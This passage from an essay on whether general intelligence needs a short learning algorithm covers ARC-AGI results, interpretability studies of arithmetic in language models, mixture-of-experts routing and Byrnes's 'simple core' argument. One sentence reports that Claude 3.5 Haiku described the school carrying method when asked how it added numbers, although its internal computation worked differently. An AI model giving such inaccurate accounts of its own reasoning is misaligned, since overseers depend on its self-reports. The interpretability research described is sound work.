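Large models have since scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's July 2026 report *Claude Opus 5* lists a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model.

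| System | Weights | Training before the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% | About 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus embeddings | About a thousand puzzles, with altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Vast amounts of text, images and code | 98% | 77% |

The comparison is rough because the small systems' scores come from public puzzles, while the large models' scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. Developers may also have trained the large models on similar puzzles. Even so, the gap on ARC-AGI-2 is too large for these differences to explain.

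CompressARC's 20% is still remarkable for a system with no experience, and shows that looking for short descriptions can solve some new problems without prior knowledge. But its designers knew what the puzzles were like, and built the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference to how it works. That assumption suits ARC but would be useless for learning grammar. Both small systems are therefore short but narrow. The evidence for short *general* learners comes from the large models, whose generality depends on enormous training sets.

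### One procedure or a bag of tricks?

A network trained with a short learning rule might learn a few general procedures or thousands of unrelated tricks. Arithmetic is a good test case because it has a general procedure, which children learn at school.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, using numbers small enough for the model to read each as a single token. To find out which parts of the network mattered, they gave a model one problem, replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

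A few components copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the middle and later layers then produced the answer. The identified parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these arithmetic problems. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get good answers.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded to a range of values for one of the numbers. No single neuron computes that 226 − 68 is 158, but several imprecise clues can together determine the exact answer. For example, "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third clue could rule out the last two. Nikankin and colleagues found that 91% of the most important neurons followed rules of this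 sort, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

This looks like a small-scale version of the ensemble hypothesis. The 91% figure is somewhat generous, since a neuron counted if its behaviour overlapped with one of the researchers' categories by 60%. More importantly, a collection of simple rules may have an underlying order. In February 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined addition in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of clocks that go round every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On the ten-step clock, moving 6 steps and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 15. They argued that the models add numbers by combining such rotations, a procedure that can be stated in one sentence.

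Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for such circular patterns and considered them part of a more complicated mechanism. Both descriptions may be right. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 looks like an isolated trick on its own, but it could also represent one position in a circular pattern.

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Some parts of the last-digit pathway were also active when the model predicted dates in academic citations, so they serve more than one kind of task. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

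All these experiments concern answers that a model gives immediately. A model can also write out long addition digit by digit, or write a program to do it, and then it follows a general procedure even if heuristics produce each step. So trained networks can contain both general procedures and heuristics, and finding either one doesn't show that everything a network has learned is simple or that all of it is a patchwork.

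### Specialists that nobody designed

Many large models have an explicit division into specialists, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention in their case for specialisation. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the importance the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, has 256 experts to choose from in most layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. It has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion at a time.

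All the experts begin as copies of the same design with different random weights, and nobody assigns them subjects such as chemistry or poetry. The developers of Mixtral, an earlier model with eight experts per layer, found little specialisation by subject. The router's choices depended more on surface features, such as the indentation in computer code. The developers of OLMoE, a later open model, found much clearer specialisation by subject.

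Increasing the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model from eight to 256 adds billions of weights but changes only one number in the code. Such a model is a working example of the specialist-builder that DragonGod's commenter described, and people can read its source code.

### Does a simpler core remain undiscovered?

Byrnes thinks these systems are the wrong place to look for the algorithm behind human intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. He thinks developers compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

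His evidence for the core is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a single learning algorithm. The same basic brain design lets people found companies, fly to the Moon or learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. When he wrote, no AI system could start a business and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help, and he expects that language models never will.

Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how the two learn. In his view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but limits how capable they can become. Children can go beyond the language they are exposed to. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created their own, and Byrnes doubts that untrained language models would ever do the same. He compares the missing algorithm to AlphaZero, which learned without human games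 to imitate. He guesses that once researchers find the algorithm, they could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card.

Some of this is hard to test because nobody has given a large population of untrained models the years of talking to one another that the children in Nicaragua had. Companies and Moon landings also depend on the accumulated culture that Henrich and Pope describe. People learn much of that culture through other people's words, though humans had to create it first.

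One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Suitcases went without wheels for decades, and many mathematical proofs that were very hard to discover turned out to be elegant. This reply is fair, but it shows only that an undiscovered algorithm of this kind is possible.

A more serious objection from critics is that language models also have a simple core, in the sense that a guide of about 30 pages could explain how they work, yet turning that core into today's systems took years of research. A short description of Byrnes's missing algorithm therefore wouldn't imply the quick path to a finished system that he expects. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 addition that many of the improvements to language models come from their dependence on data and computation, and wouldn't apply to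 a brain-like system.

The critics also suspect that the brain's learning algorithm is more complicated than a transformer's, because evolution built it in small steps and it may be a collection of innovations. Byrnes thinks people overestimate the brain's complexity. The genome is large enough to encode either a simple algorithm or a complicated one.

The transformer shows that a few thousand lines of code can produce broad abilities. If Byrnes is right, the cortex is a second short learner that does so, and it needs far less data. Neither example would show that a general learner *has* to be short, since engineers mostly build learners they can understand. The Hutter Prize is one of the few places where people have kept adding parts to a long, messy learner for twenty years, and that learner has stayed within a few per cent of the best transformer.
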